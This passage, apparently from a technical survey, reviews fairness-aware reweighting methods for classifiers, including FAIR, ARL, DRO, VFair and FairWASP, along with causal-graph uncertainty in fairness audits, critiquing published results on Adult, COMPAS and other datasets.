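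Such questions cannot always be settled from data, because several graphs can imply the same statistical relations and so form an equivalence class. The observed data may therefore not determine a unique value for a causal measure of fairness, a problem that *PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes as common to all such measures. Xu and colleagues assume for CFGAN that the data do determine a unique value.

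Valério and colleagues measure how much the choice of graph matters. They draw repeated random samples from the data, run a discovery algorithm on each, and list all the graphs in the resulting equivalence classes. For each graph, they fit a linear causal model and compute how many of a classifier's predictions would switch if a person's protected attribute were different. The spread of these results shows how much they depend on the graph.

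On Adult, the audit covered three classifiers that did not use sex as a feature. When the discovery algorithm could draw any causal arrow, the audit indicated no discrimination, with high uncertainty. The algorithm was then required to place age, sex, race and native country before variables such as education and occupation, with no arrows among those four. With the same data and classifiers, the audit now indicated with confidence that the classifiers were unfair to women. The second result is more believable because a person's occupation cannot change their age, but it came from these constraints as much as from the data.

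A similar restriction gave more stable estimates on COMPAS. A random forest predicted that some White defendants would not reoffend, but it would have predicted the opposite for 42% of them if they had been Black. The 95% interval over the graphs was only 41.7% to 42.3%.

An interval can be narrow even when the assumptions behind it are wrong. In a simulation by Valério and colleagues, a logistic regression switched 58% of its negative predictions under a plausible ordering of the variables. When they also ruled out a single arrow, from the protected attribute to one feature, the figure fell to 0.4%, with an upper limit of 6.7%. A practitioner who wrongly ruled out that arrow would have confidently concluded that the classifier was fair.

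In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) applied three causal discovery procedures to the same features of the Adult dataset. Paths relevant to fairness were present, absent or unresolved depending on the procedure. They recommend that anyone making a causal claim about fairness publish its assumptions and omissions, and that institutions accept "undetermined" as a valid answer. They also separate uncertainty about the causal graph from disagreement about values. Even when the graph is known, people can disagree about whether education is a fair reason for a difference in pay or a sign of earlier disadvantage.

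Other recent methods aim for fairness without knowing the whole causal graph. Chikahara (2026), in *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, groups variables into clusters, such as all medical test results, and learns only the arrows between clusters, which takes far fewer statistical tests. Several cluster graphs may still fit the data. For each one, the method finds variables that would correct for common causes, and it trains the classifier to reduce the largest unfairness across these graphs. In experiments on synthetic and real data, this gave a better balance of fairness and accuracy than existing methods. Singh and colleagues, as summarised in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026), instead weight each candidate graph by how well it fits the data.

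Either idea could extend to sample weights. A critic could compare the predicted outcomes under several graphs, and the weights could be adjusted for the graph with the largest effect. This would protect against choosing the wrong graph from a list, but not against a missing variable. Both Chikahara and Valério and colleagues assume that no hidden cause influences two of the recorded variables, which is hard to defend for data on income or arrests.

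## Learning the weights together with the classifier

Two methods from 2020 base the weights on how well the classifier predicts each record's label, which the critics in the last two sections do not directly take into account. FAIR, by Petrović and colleagues, tends to discard records whose labels are hard to predict, while Adversarially Reweighted Learning (ARL) gives them more weight. ARL also works without the protected attribute, which many organisations do not have or are not allowed to use.

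### The three networks of FAIR

FAIR stands for Fair Adversarial Instance Re-weighting. Petrović and colleagues train three networks at once. The weighting network takes a record's features x and returns a weight between 0 and 1. The label predictor, which is also the final classifier, estimates the probability of the record's true label, P(y|x). The group predictor estimates the probability of the record's true group, P(s|x). Together they play the game

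min over weights and label predictor, max over group predictor, of Σ wᵢ [α log P(sᵢ|xᵢ) − log P(yᵢ|xᵢ)].

The term −log P(y|x) is the ordinary log loss, so the label predictor lowers the sum by predicting labels well. The group predictor raises the sum by predicting groups well. The weighting network lowers it by giving more weight to records whose label is easy to predict and whose group is hard to predict. The number α sets how much label prediction counts relative to group prediction.

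In the methods described so far, the weights had to add up to a fixed total. FAIR has no such condition, so the weighting network can discard any number of records.

### Which records FAIR keeps

The best weights are almost always 0 or 1, and the proof is short. Hold both predictors fixed at their best values. The sum is then linear in each weight, with slope

α log P(s|x) − log P(y|x).

If the slope is negative, raising the weight lowers the sum, so the best weight is 1. If the slope is positive, the best weight is 0. An intermediate weight can be best only if the slope is exactly zero. Since log P(s|x) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, and the method keeps a record when

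log P(y|x) / log P(s|x) < α.

When α = 1, the label predictor must assign a higher probability to the true label than the group predictor assigns to the true group.

| Probability of true label | Probability of true group | Ratio | α = 0.1 | α = 1 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.21 | Discard | Keep | Keep |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 9.96 | Discard | Discard | Keep |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.32 | Discard | Discard | Keep |

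The method handles the first two records as intended. The first contains a lot of information about the label and little about the group, and the second is the reverse. The third is more troubling because the group predictor can do no better than chance, so the record reveals nothing about the person's group, but with α = 1 the method still discards it because the label is hard to predict.

At α = 0 the slope is −log P(y|x), which is positive for every record because a predictor with bounded parameters is never completely certain. The best solution is therefore to discard every record, which gives a sum of zero. As α grows without limit, the method keeps every record and fairness no longer matters, provided the group predictor is also less than certain. If a record still has zero weight at very large α, Petrović and colleagues suggest that the group predictor may have overfitted.

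The proof assumes each training example can have its own weight, but the weighting network receives only the features, so two applicants with identical features get the same weight even if the employer accepted one and rejected the other. Unless it memorises individual records, the network in effect compares the average label loss with the average group loss among people with similar features.

Discarding surprising labels can help or harm. If a prejudiced employer rejected a well-qualified woman, her label is hard to predict, and a classifier is probably better off without it. But if the employer hired a woman against its usual pattern, her label is equally hard to predict, and discarding it leaves the classifier with less evidence that such women can be hired.

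This also makes it less certain that a weight indicates how fair a record is. Petrović and colleagues raised α from 0 on German Credit until a first record had a weight near 1. It belonged to a male manager with a good credit rating, his own home and no other debtors. The next two belonged to a female manager with a good rating, who had worked for at least seven years, and an unemployed man with a bad rating. Petrović and colleagues conclude that sex played no part in these ratings. This seems plausible, but a low ratio can also mean that the rating was easy to predict. The three people had borrowed 18,424, 14,318 and 15,857 marks, compared with an average of about 3,300 in the dataset, so the network may have been responding to extreme inputs.

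### Random weights and results on five tasks

The version described so far is called FAIR-scalar. Three variants make the weights random. In FAIR-Bernoulli, the weighting network outputs the probability of keeping a record, and each training step draws a weight of 0 or 1. In the two beta variants, the network outputs the two parameters of a beta distribution, from which the method draws a weight between 0 and 1.

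The variants also differ in how they train the weighting network. FAIR-Bernoulli and one beta variant use the score-function estimator, which multiplies the gradient of the log probability of the drawn weight by the resulting loss. This makes the gradients noisier. The other beta variant writes the random weight as a differentiable function of the parameters and separate noise, so the gradient can pass through it. Petrović and colleagues hope randomness will counteract the pull towards 0 and 1.

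They tested the variants on Adult, German Credit and two health datasets. They used German Credit twice, once with sex as the protected attribute and once with age. One health dataset has records of 66,994 hospital patients, with readmission within 30 days as the label and sex as the protected attribute. The other has records of 15,830 people, with high or low medical spending as the label and race as the protected attribute.

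They measured predictive performance by the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random record with label 1 above a random record with label 0. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level. One of their fairness measures is the average odds gap, which is the mean of two gaps between groups, one in the false positive rate and one in the true positive rate. The table shows some of their results on Adult.

| Method | AUC | Average odds gap (points) | True positive gap (points) | Parity gap (points) |
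|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAIR-scalar | 0.891 | 8.5 | 10.9 | 16.7 |
| FAIR-scalar, different α | 0.881 | 11.5 | 15.4 | 9.2 |
| FAIR-beta | 0.866 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 15.9 |
| Adversarial encoder, probabilistic | 0.890 | 7.9 | 9.3 | 17.2 |
| Kamiran and Calders' weights, random forest | 0.888 | 10.4 | 14.3 | 16.7 |
| Kamiran and Calders' weights, neural network | 0.851 | 1.5 | 6.4 | 11.1 |
| The same, different setting | 0.849 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 12.3 |

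FAIR-scalar ranks people better than a neural network trained with the simple weights, but its average odds gap is several times as large. Someone who cares mainly about differences in error rates between groups might well prefer the simple weights. The probabilistic encoder, an extra baseline that Petrović and colleagues built, has an AUC within 0.001 of FAIR-scalar's and a slightly smaller odds gap.

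The figure of 1.5 is probably too low. An average of two absolute gaps can't be less than half of either one, and half of 6.4 is 3.2. Petrović and colleagues define the measure with absolute values but may have computed it without them, so that gaps in opposite directions partly cancel. If so, the true average for this model would be 4.9 or 7.9 points. For the model in the last row it would be at most 2.5, so the formula still compares well with FAIR.

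Petrović and colleagues judge the methods by their Pareto front, the set of models that no other model beats on both AUC and fairness. Half of the 20 models on the Adult front are FAIR models, which they take as a sign of FAIR's superiority. But FAIR would be expected to supply a large share of the front because it made up 44% of the models compared. It had four variants with eight values of α each, or 32 models, while the seven competing methods together had 41.

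The results on the other tasks vary:

- On hospital readmission, only FAIR models reached the front, with AUCs from 0.780 to 0.795 and average odds gaps of at most 1.4 points.
- On medical spending, FAIR-Bernoulli had the highest AUC, 0.856, with an odds gap of 7.4 points. A random forest trained on features altered by Feldman and colleagues' method reached 0.842 with a gap of 2.7.
- On German Credit with age, no method stood out. One FAIR-Bernoulli model had a parity gap of only 0.2 points but a true positive gap of 56.7.
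- On German Credit with sex, one FAIR-beta model had the highest AUC, 0.804, and an odds gap of 0.5 points. The other 12 models on the front came from competitors.

The German Credit results rest on test sets of 150 people, so the readmission result is the strongest evidence for FAIR.

### Gaps of exactly zero

Two of the FAIR-Bernoulli models on the readmission front have AUCs of 0.780 and 0.787, and all three of their fairness gaps are 0.000. Gaps this small among 10,050 test patients are suspicious, because a classifier that predicts "not readmitted" for everyone treats the sexes identically and so has no gaps. Such a classifier can still have a high AUC, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If no patient's estimated probability exceeds 50%, every prediction is "no", even though the scores may rank patients well.

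FAIR's rule for keeping records could produce this outcome. Suppose two types of people are equally common. Among type a, 5% have the favourable label and half are men. Among type b, 60% have the favourable label and 70% are men. If the predictors' only input is the type, the average ratio is 0.29 for a and 1.10 for b. With α = 1, the method keeps type a and discards type b, which has 60 of every 65 favourable labels. Always predicting the unfavourable label would then be correct for 95% of the remaining records.

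Four other models in the same results have zeros for all three gaps, and three of them have AUCs below 0.6, which suggests that they had learned little. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups*, warn of a similar problem with methods that only enforce equal AUCs between groups, because a model with an AUC of 0.5 for every group satisfies the condition perfectly.

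This explanation is an inference, because Petrović and colleagues do not report how many people their classifiers accept. A classifier that predicted readmission for only a few patients would also have gaps that round to zero. The share of positive predictions in each group would show whether the explanation is right, and any paper that reports a very small gap should include it.

### ARL and the worst-off group

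FAIR needs the protected attribute of every training record. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, designed ARL for cases where privacy or regulation rules this out. They also try to maximise the model's performance for the group it serves worst, instead of closing a gap. They call this goal max-min fairness and take it from the philosopher John Rawls.

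Max-min fairness, which maximizes performance for the worst-off group, can lead to a different choice of model than closing the gap between groups. Suppose one model has an AUC of 0.90 for men and 0.80 for women, and another has 0.78 for both. The second has no gap, but the first is better for both groups, so it is the choice under max-min fairness. Lahoti and colleagues argue that this is the right choice in areas such as healthcare and face recognition, where nobody gains if the model becomes worse for the better-served group.

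If the groups were known, training could minimise the average loss of the worst-off group, the one whose average loss is highest:

min over models h, max over groups s, of the average loss of h in group s.

Without group labels, a method has to estimate which people are worst off. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) does this with distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). The user states how small the smallest group might be, say 20% of the data, and the method protects any set of records of at least that size. It does so by giving more weight to the records with the highest losses, some of which may be outliers or have wrong labels.

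ARL adds the condition that the badly predicted records must form a group that a simple model can pick out from the features and the label. Lahoti and colleagues call such groups computationally identifiable. In their illustration, a classifier makes most of its mistakes on records that lie low on the vertical axis and have a positive label. One group dominates this region, so improving predictions there helps that group even though nobody recorded who belongs to it. Scattered errors caused by random noise form no such region. ARL relies on the correlation between protected attributes and other features, which also makes deleting the protected attributes ineffective.

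### How ARL sets the weights

ARL has two networks. The learner h predicts the label from the features. The adversary f receives the features and the label, and returns a number between 0 and 1. They play the game

min over the learner, max over the adversary, of Σ wᵢ · ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ is the cross-entropy loss. The adversary raises the weighted loss by giving higher weights to regions where the learner does badly. The learner then improves there, and training alternates between the two.

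Without a limit, the adversary could increase the loss for ever by scaling up all the weights. The method therefore sets

wᵢ = 1 + n · f(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σⱼ f(xⱼ, yⱼ),

where n is the number of records. If f returns 0.9 for one record and 0.1 for three others, its average is 0.3 and the weights are 4, 1.33, 1.33 and 1.33.

The average weight is always 2 and no weight is below 1, so every record keeps at least half of the average weight. Dividing the weighted loss by n makes the effect clearer:

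(1/n) Σ wᵢℓᵢ = average loss + Σ fᵢℓᵢ / Σ fᵢ.

The first term is the ordinary training loss, and the second is the average loss in the region the adversary chooses. Unlike FAIR, ARL cannot set every example's weight to zero. But it has no budget like the one on the Wasserstein-guided weights, so individual weights can still become large.

Lahoti and colleagues got their best results with a linear adversary in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (2020). A more flexible adversary can pick out individual outliers, which would make ARL resemble DRO. One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers asked whether more complex adversaries did worse because they were only finding outliers.

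### Results on Adult, LSAC and COMPAS

Lahoti and colleagues used the Adult, COMPAS and LSAC datasets. LSAC covers 27,479 law students, and the task is to predict who passes the bar exam. They divided people into Black and White, men and women, and the four combinations, and used these groups only for evaluation. The results are averages over ten runs, and those for DRO come from the version tuned for the best overall AUC.

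| Dataset | Method | Overall AUC | AUC of worst-off group | AUC of smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Equal weights | 0.898 | 0.867 | 0.875 |
| Adult | DRO | 0.899 | 0.869 | 0.933 |
| Adult | ARL | 0.907 | 0.881 | 0.942 |
| LSAC | Equal weights | 0.813 | 0.790 | 0.824 |
| LSAC | DRO | 0.709 | 0.683 | 0.729 |
| LSAC | ARL | 0.823 | 0.798 | 0.832 |
| COMPAS | Equal weights | 0.748 | 0.674 | 0.774 |
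| COMPAS | DRO | 0.699 | 0.616 | 0.704 |
| COMPAS | ARL | 0.743 | 0.658 | 0.785 |

ARL improved every figure on Adult and LSAC. On COMPAS it helped the smallest group but lowered the AUC of the worst-off group by 1.6 points, so it failed at its main goal there. It beat DRO throughout.

The results on Adult show that max-min fairness can increase inequality. With equal weights, the AUC was 0.882 for both men and women. With ARL, it rose to 0.885 for men and 0.930 for women, creating a gap of 4.5 points. White men now had the lowest AUC among the subgroups, at 0.881, so the "worst-off" group in this sense need not be socially disadvantaged. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, concludes more generally that improving the worst case does not necessarily improve parity.

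A model can also have a high AUC within each group without treating the groups alike. It can rank women correctly among themselves and still give nearly all of them lower scores than men.

Lahoti and colleagues compared ARL with a method that penalises differences in false positive rates. The penalty left gaps of only 2 to 5 points between the sexes, but on Adult the worst-off group's AUC was 0.835, lower than with equal weights. On LSAC, the worst-off group's AUC was slightly higher with the penalty than with ARL (0.805 against 0.798). So closing a gap and helping the worst-off group are different tasks, and neither method was best at both on every dataset.

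### Does the adversary find the protected groups?

Lahoti and colleagues attribute the weak result on COMPAS to groups that are hard to identify. They trained a linear model to predict race and sex from the features and the label. Its accuracy for race and sex was 90% and 84% on Adult, 94% and 58% on LSAC, and 61% and 78% on COMPAS.

These accuracies are poor evidence because a model can score equally well by predicting the larger group for everyone. About nine tenths of the Black and White people in Adult are White, so a model with 90% accuracy may have learned nothing that predicts race. The 84% for sex is more informative, since only about two thirds of the people in Adult are men. A balanced error rate would have been better evidence.

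A NeurIPS reviewer found the COMPAS result surprising and concerning. Prior records and arrests are known to reflect racial bias, so one would expect them to reveal race. If ARL cannot find racial groups in such data, it may miss the groups that matter in many other applications.

On Adult, the adversary seems to have responded largely to the label. The weights formed two clusters, near 1 and near 4. Misclassified people had high weights, as expected, but so did everyone who earned more than $50,000, including the people whom the learner classified correctly. Only 23% of the records have this label, so ARL was partly correcting the imbalance between the two labels.

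Results with fixed weights also suggest that much of the gain for small groups comes from letting weights depend on the label. Weighting each person by the inverse of their group's share of the data gave the smallest group on Adult an AUC of 0.883, little better than the 0.875 with equal weights. Using the share of people with the same group and label instead gave 0.932, close to ARL's 0.942. Lahoti and colleagues reasonably see it as a strength that ARL does better without knowing the groups, but it would still be useful to know how well a single extra weight for all high earners would do.

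### Wrong labels

ARL cannot distinguish a record that is hard to predict from one whose label is wrong. To test the effect of this, Lahoti and colleagues flipped a growing share of the training labels on Adult at random and measured the AUC for women on clean test data. ARL and DRO deteriorated about equally until the share of wrong labels passed 20%, the group size the researchers had set for DRO, after which DRO did much worse. ARL was more robust to a shortage of women in the training data, and it beat both DRO and equal weights at every proportion of women tested.

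Biased labels are a worse problem than random errors. If an employer has rejected well-qualified women, these rejections are hard to predict from their qualifications. The adversary would give them more weight if it could identify them, which would train the learner to reproduce them. FAIR would tend to discard the same records. But ARL's response is better when the employer rightly hired a woman against its usual pattern. The choice between the methods depends on whether surprising labels are mostly mistakes or mostly valuable exceptions, which neither method can determine from the data.

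*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, which proposed DRO, calls the method unsuitable for high-stakes fairness decisions about loans, criminality or admissions, because the groups it protects may differ from the demographic groups that have suffered discrimination. ARL's requirement that groups be identifiable reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The DRO paper also acknowledges that its approach is open to objections raised against Rawls, including that it is extremely averse to risk and focuses on an abstract worst-off group instead of real people.

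### Weights for recognising speakers

Jin, Ju and colleagues, in *Adversarial Reweighting for Speaker Verification Fairness* (2022), adapted ARL to speaker verification, which decides whether two recordings come from the same person. Here the loss depends on comparisons between speakers in a batch, so a record has no loss of its own to weight. They tried three solutions:

- The first computes a speaker's weight from the speaker's similarity to all the others in the batch.
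- The second sorts speakers into clusters of similar voices and gives the adversary the cluster in place of a label.
- The third combines the cluster-based weights of two speakers into a weight for the pair.

The adversary received the learner's embedding of a voice instead of the audio. The training data contained about 1.09 million recordings of 5,994 speakers. The results below are equal error rates, measured at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common.

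| Speakers | Equal weights (%) | Clusters (%) | Weighted pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.17 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Women | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Men | 1.39 | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| United States | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| United Kingdom | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Other nationalities | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.22 |

The table shows the better of two versions of weighted pairs. That version reduced the gap between men and women from 0.70 to 0.58 points. The results by nationality are less convincing. Jin and colleagues report that the standard deviation across the three nationality groups fell from 0.21 to 0.19, but this was partly because the best-served group, British speakers, did worse. The worst-served group did not improve. The cluster version helped all three groups and is better by the max-min standard, although its standard deviation was slightly higher, at 0.20.

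### Replications and later comparisons

Readers can check the original results with *Reproducibility Project*, a code repository by TomFrederik that re-implements ARL, extends it to images, and includes its own logs and the published figures.

*When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes* (Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson, 2023) reports the broadest independent test of ARL. They compared 14 classifiers on four tasks: predicting public health insurance, employment, law school admission and the readmission of diabetes patients. They ran each classifier ten times, with sex as the protected attribute. They name ARL as one of four methods that performed consistently well, along with Kamiran and Calders' weights. On three of the four datasets, they found ARL comparable to methods that use the protected attribute.

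The results for individual datasets are less favourable to ARL. Its fairness varied widely between runs on health insurance, and it did not equalise the odds on employment. It was stable and fair on law school admission and diabetes, but classifiers without any fairness method were also roughly fair on these two. The fairness measure also adds the signed gaps in true and false positive rates, so gaps in opposite directions can cancel.

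Ghosh and colleagues repeated the tests after flipping the recorded sex of between 10% and 90% of people at random. They were surprised that Kamiran and Calders' weights still worked well. But when half of the entries are flipped, recorded sex is random, and the formula gives everyone a weight of about 1. Any fair result must then come from the dataset or the classifier, not from the weights. By contrast, Wu, Lin and colleagues found that a method that equalises AUCs became markedly less fair on Adult as they flipped up to half of the group labels.

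Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) found almost no effect of ARL in another comparison, reported in *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior*. They measured the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases found. They also treated the yes-or-no labels as numbers and measured the squared error.

| Dataset and measure for the worst-off group | Equal weights | ARL | VFair |
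|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, F1 score (higher is better) | 72.17 | 71.85 | 72.74 |
| CelebA, F1 score (higher is better) | 70.17 | 70.39 | 75.70 |
| Law School, squared error × 100 (lower is better) | 19.75 | 19.72 | 19.08 |
| COMPAS, squared error × 100 (lower is better) | 24.49 | 24.26 | 23.83 |

VFair is the method that Wang and colleagues propose. It tries to make the losses of all records as similar as possible without raising their average. They show that each training step is equivalent to using the weights

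wᵢ = λ + (ℓᵢ − mean ℓ) / sd(ℓ),

where sd(ℓ) is the standard deviation of the losses and the method adjusts λ at each step to keep the weights from becoming negative. Like ARL's weights, these rise where the classifier does badly, but they need no adversary.

These results do not directly contradict those of Lahoti and colleagues, who measured the AUC, but they suggest that ARL's benefit depends on the measure and may disappear once a threshold turns scores into decisions. Wang and colleagues also found only limited gains in classification for their own method, unless it sacrificed overall performance. Their explanation is that accuracy depends only on which side of the threshold a prediction falls, so making losses more equal often leaves accuracy unchanged.

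ARL also performed worse than a newer method on LFWA, a dataset of face photographs. That method, from *Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information* (2026), adjusts the features using unprotected attributes that correlate with protected ones. In both this comparison and the one with VFair, the inventors of the rival method ran ARL, so the independent test by Ghosh and colleagues deserves more weight.

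### When the protected attribute may be collected

ARL doesn't need the protected attribute for training, but Ghosh and colleagues point out that testing the model for fairness and monitoring it after deployment still require it. The law sometimes permits these uses. Lahoti and colleagues cite a US lending rule that, as of 2020, generally barred creditors from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, with exceptions mainly for testing compliance with fair-lending rules. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation places special restrictions on data about ethnic origin, religion and health, but not on data about sex. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows providers of high-risk systems to process this specially protected data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. Permission to collect an attribute for testing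 does not automatically extend to training, so an organisation may be able to audit ARL with data it could not use to train FAIR.

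## Why the training can fail, and ways to find weights without an adversary

Ordinary training lowers a single loss, so a falling loss shows progress. In adversarial training, the weights and the discriminator are trained to move the same quantity in opposite directions, and no single number shows whether the groups are getting closer. Zhao and colleagues plot the training loss as evidence that their method is stable, using about 300 steps on the CelebA sample with 90% men. They plot the same loss for a network without weights, so it must be the classification loss, which can level off while the weights still match the groups badly.

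### Overshooting and cycling

The closed-form weight step of the Wasserstein method goes as far as the budget T allows, even when a shorter step would match the groups. Suppose again that the source is 80% type a and 20% type b, and the target is 50% of each. A critic trained at equal weights scores type a high and type b low. If the weights average 1, the step gives type b a share of 0.2 + 0.4√T, capped at 1.

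| T | Weight of a | Weight of b | Share of b | Distance from the target share (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 20% | 30 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 2 | 40% | 10 |
| 0.5625 | 0.625 | 2.5 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 60% | 10 |
| 2.25 | 0.25 | 4 | 80% | 30 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 100% | 50 |

Any budget above 2.25 leaves the source further from the target than it was without weights. A budget of 5, which both Wasserstein papers used, would put all the weight on b.

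Overshooting is easy to detect, because the weighted source then has a lower average score than the target under the same critic. The budget at which the two averages are equal is

T = (difference between the average scores / standard deviation of the source scores)²,

provided that no weight is cut off at zero. With a score of 1 for a and 0 for b, this is (0.3/0.4)², or 0.5625. Equal averages do not guarantee equal distributions, as the example with working hours showed.

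Another remedy is to train a new critic on the weighted data. After an overshoot, the new critic scores b high, so the next step moves weight back to a. But if every step uses the whole budget, the weights never converge. With T = 4, the source alternates between all b and all a. Even with T = 1, it alternates between 60% b and no b, because removing b completely takes a budget of only 0.25.

Shorter steps stop the cycle. Fictitious play, a classic technique from game theory, trains each new critic on the average of all the weights so far, including the equal weights at the start. With T = 4, the average share of b is 60%, 40%, 55%, 44% and 53% in successive rounds. It approaches one half, although each separate step still goes to an extreme. The exponentiated-gradient update has a similar effect when its step size shrinks over time.

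Zhao and colleagues' procedure does not cycle in this way, because they train every critic at equal weights. For the same reason, it can't correct an overshoot. If the embeddings stayed the same, each round would produce the same weights. The embeddings do change, but the feature extractor trains only to predict labels, so nothing directs it towards matching the groups better. The small parity gaps in their experiments suggest that overshooting doesn't necessarily ruin the classifier, but the gaps don't show that the weights matched the groups.

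### Errors in the estimated distance

Zhao and colleagues cite two papers on critics' errors in estimating the Wasserstein distance, *How Well Do WGANs Estimate the Wasserstein Metric?* (2019) and *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (2021). The later title suggests that a critic can be useful even if its estimate is wrong.

The weight step standardises the critic's scores, so a critic whose scores are all ten times too large produces exactly the same weights. Only the order and relative spacing of the majority records' scores affect the weights. The distance, however, changes with the scale of the scores, so it is a poor measure of success.

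Several errors can affect the estimated distance at once. A critic that is not fully optimised gives an estimate that is too small, because the true distance is the maximum over all permitted critics. A critic steeper than the Lipschitz condition allows can give one that is too large. Small batches also tend to make the estimate too large, because random samples differ even when the groups do not.

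Suppose that half of the men and half of the women have some yes-or-no feature, so the true distance between the two groups is zero. In a batch of nine men and one woman, the woman either has the feature or lacks it, and the average distance between the two samples is 0.5. In a batch of 900 men and 100 women, it is about 0.04.

This is why Zhao and colleagues use large batches, with 1,000 photographs on CelebA and 1,000 men and 500 women on Adult. They also note warnings in other papers that large batches can make a neural network's approximation fail. Large batches also help less when there are many features. If the data fill d > 2 dimensions, the sampling error shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of records. In ten dimensions, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many records. The CelebA embeddings have 512 dimensions, although the photographs probably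 vary along far fewer.

Another problem is that the distance after weighting appears to come from the critic used in training, and the weights were chosen to lower that critic's estimate. In the example with working hours, the old critic would give a distance of 0 at T = 0.5, when the true distance is 2 hours. The reported fall to 0.23 on CelebA would be more convincing if it came from a new critic trained on the weighted photographs.

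### Discriminators that are too weak or that memorise

A discriminator that is too weak makes the same guess for everyone, so every source record has the same loss. One that has memorised the training data has a loss near zero on every record. In both cases, the exponentiated-gradient update multiplies all the source weights by the same factor and the rescaling cancels it, so the weights don't change and training seems to have converged.

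The discriminator's balanced accuracy on training and held-out data shows which fault is present. If it is near 50% on both, either the discriminator is too weak or the groups match, and testing a stronger discriminator can show which. If it is near 100% on the training data and much lower on the held-out data, the discriminator has memorised the training data.

Partial memorisation may do more damage. With the 0–1 loss and a step size of 1, each round multiplies a misclassified record's weight by e (about 2.7) relative to the correctly classified records. If the discriminator happens to misclassify a record five times in a row, its relative weight grows by a factor of 148, even if the record looks nothing like the target. Computing the losses on held-out data reduces this risk, and it improved the neural-network results of Ozery-Flato and colleagues.

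### Weights that collapse

The linear weight step puts all the weight on one record if there is no budget, or on a few records if the budget is loose. A useful warning sign is a low effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is the number of equally weighted records that would give about the same precision.

Ozery-Flato and colleagues give an error bound that grows as the weights become more uneven. For outcomes between −1 and 1 and a confidence level of 95%, the part of the bound that depends on the weights is about 5.4 divided by the square root of the effective sample size, which is 0.05 with 10,000 effective records and 0.54 with 100. Typical errors are much smaller than this worst case, but they grow in the same proportion.

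When the weights have no fixed total, they can all go to zero. FAIR's best weights are almost always 0 or 1, and with a small α they are all 0. The weighted loss also falls to zero, so this failure can be mistaken for successful training. A less obvious failure occurs when the weights go to zero for only one kind of record, such as women with the favourable label, and the classifier can't learn about them.

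Fixing the total weight prevents the weights from all going to zero, and a budget or a minimum weight, as in ARL, prevents the weight from concentrating on a few records. Requiring a minimum total weight for each combination of group and label also keeps every combination in the data. These conditions are linear, so the solvers that Zhao and colleagues use can handle them. Printing the total for each combination during training is useful even without this requirement.

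### Noise from random weights

FAIR-Bernoulli keeps or discards each record at random and learns the probability p of keeping it. If keeping a record changes the training objective by c, the expected change is p·c, and its slope with respect to p is c. The score-function estimator estimates this slope as c/p when the method keeps the record and 0 when it does not. The estimate is correct on average, but for p = 0.01 it is 100c about once in a hundred draws and 0 otherwise, so its standard deviation is about ten times the slope.

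Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from the loss reduces the estimator's noise without changing its average. In this one-record example, a baseline of c(1 − p) removes the noise entirely. With many records the best baseline is unknown, but a rough one usually helps, as do larger batches. To see whether noise is a problem, one can train twice with different random seeds and check whether each record gets a similar weight both times.

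Random weights may also counteract the pull towards 0 and 1 less than Petrović and colleagues hoped. FAIR's objective is linear in each weight when the predictors are fixed, so a random weight with an average of 0.3 has the same expected effect as a fixed weight of 0.3. The best average weight is therefore still 0 or 1, though randomness may help the search to explore.

### Auditing the weights with new discriminators

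Most of these faults leave a difference between the groups that the training discriminator misses. A direct test is to train new discriminators that had no part in choosing the weights:

1. Set aside some records before learning the weights. A weighting network can then compute weights for them.
2. Rescale the weights so that both groups have the same total, and divide the set-aside records into two halves.
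3. On one half, train several kinds of discriminator, such as a logistic regression, a set of decision trees and a small neural network. Give them the label as well as the features.
4. Measure their balanced accuracy on the other half.
5. Repeat the test with equal weights. If the discriminators cannot separate the groups even then, the test is too weak to reveal anything.

Free weights complicate the first step because they exist only for the training records. One option is to fit a model that predicts the weights from features and labels, then apply it to the new records. Another is to split the weighted training records instead. This can detect a weak training discriminator, but not weights that fit only the records they were learned on.

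The discriminator's balanced accuracy needs a margin of error. With an effective sample size of 100 in each group, a discriminator that has learned nothing will usually score between 43% and 57%. With 10,000, the range is about 49.3% to 50.7%. A score outside the range can be converted to a parity gap using the relation between error rate and gap. For example, a balanced accuracy of 55% means that some classifier has a parity gap of 10 points on the weighted data.

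### FairWASP: staying close to the original data

The simplest way to avoid the problems of adversarial training is to find the weights without an adversary. Xiong, Dalmasso and colleagues do this in *FairWASP* (2024) by solving a single optimisation problem. They keep the weighted dataset as close as possible to the original in Wasserstein distance, subject to a limit on the parity gap in its labels. Zhao and colleagues use the same distance to bring two groups together.

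If p is the weighted acceptance rate in a group and q is the overall rate in the original data, the limit requires both p/q and q/p to be at most 1 + ε. The same limit applies to rejection rates. A variant called FairWASP-PW compares the groups with each other instead. Setting ε to 0.25 in this variant is equivalent to applying the 80 percent rule to both acceptances and rejections. Its optimization problem is not convex, so Xiong and colleagues try different overall rates and solve the original problem for each.

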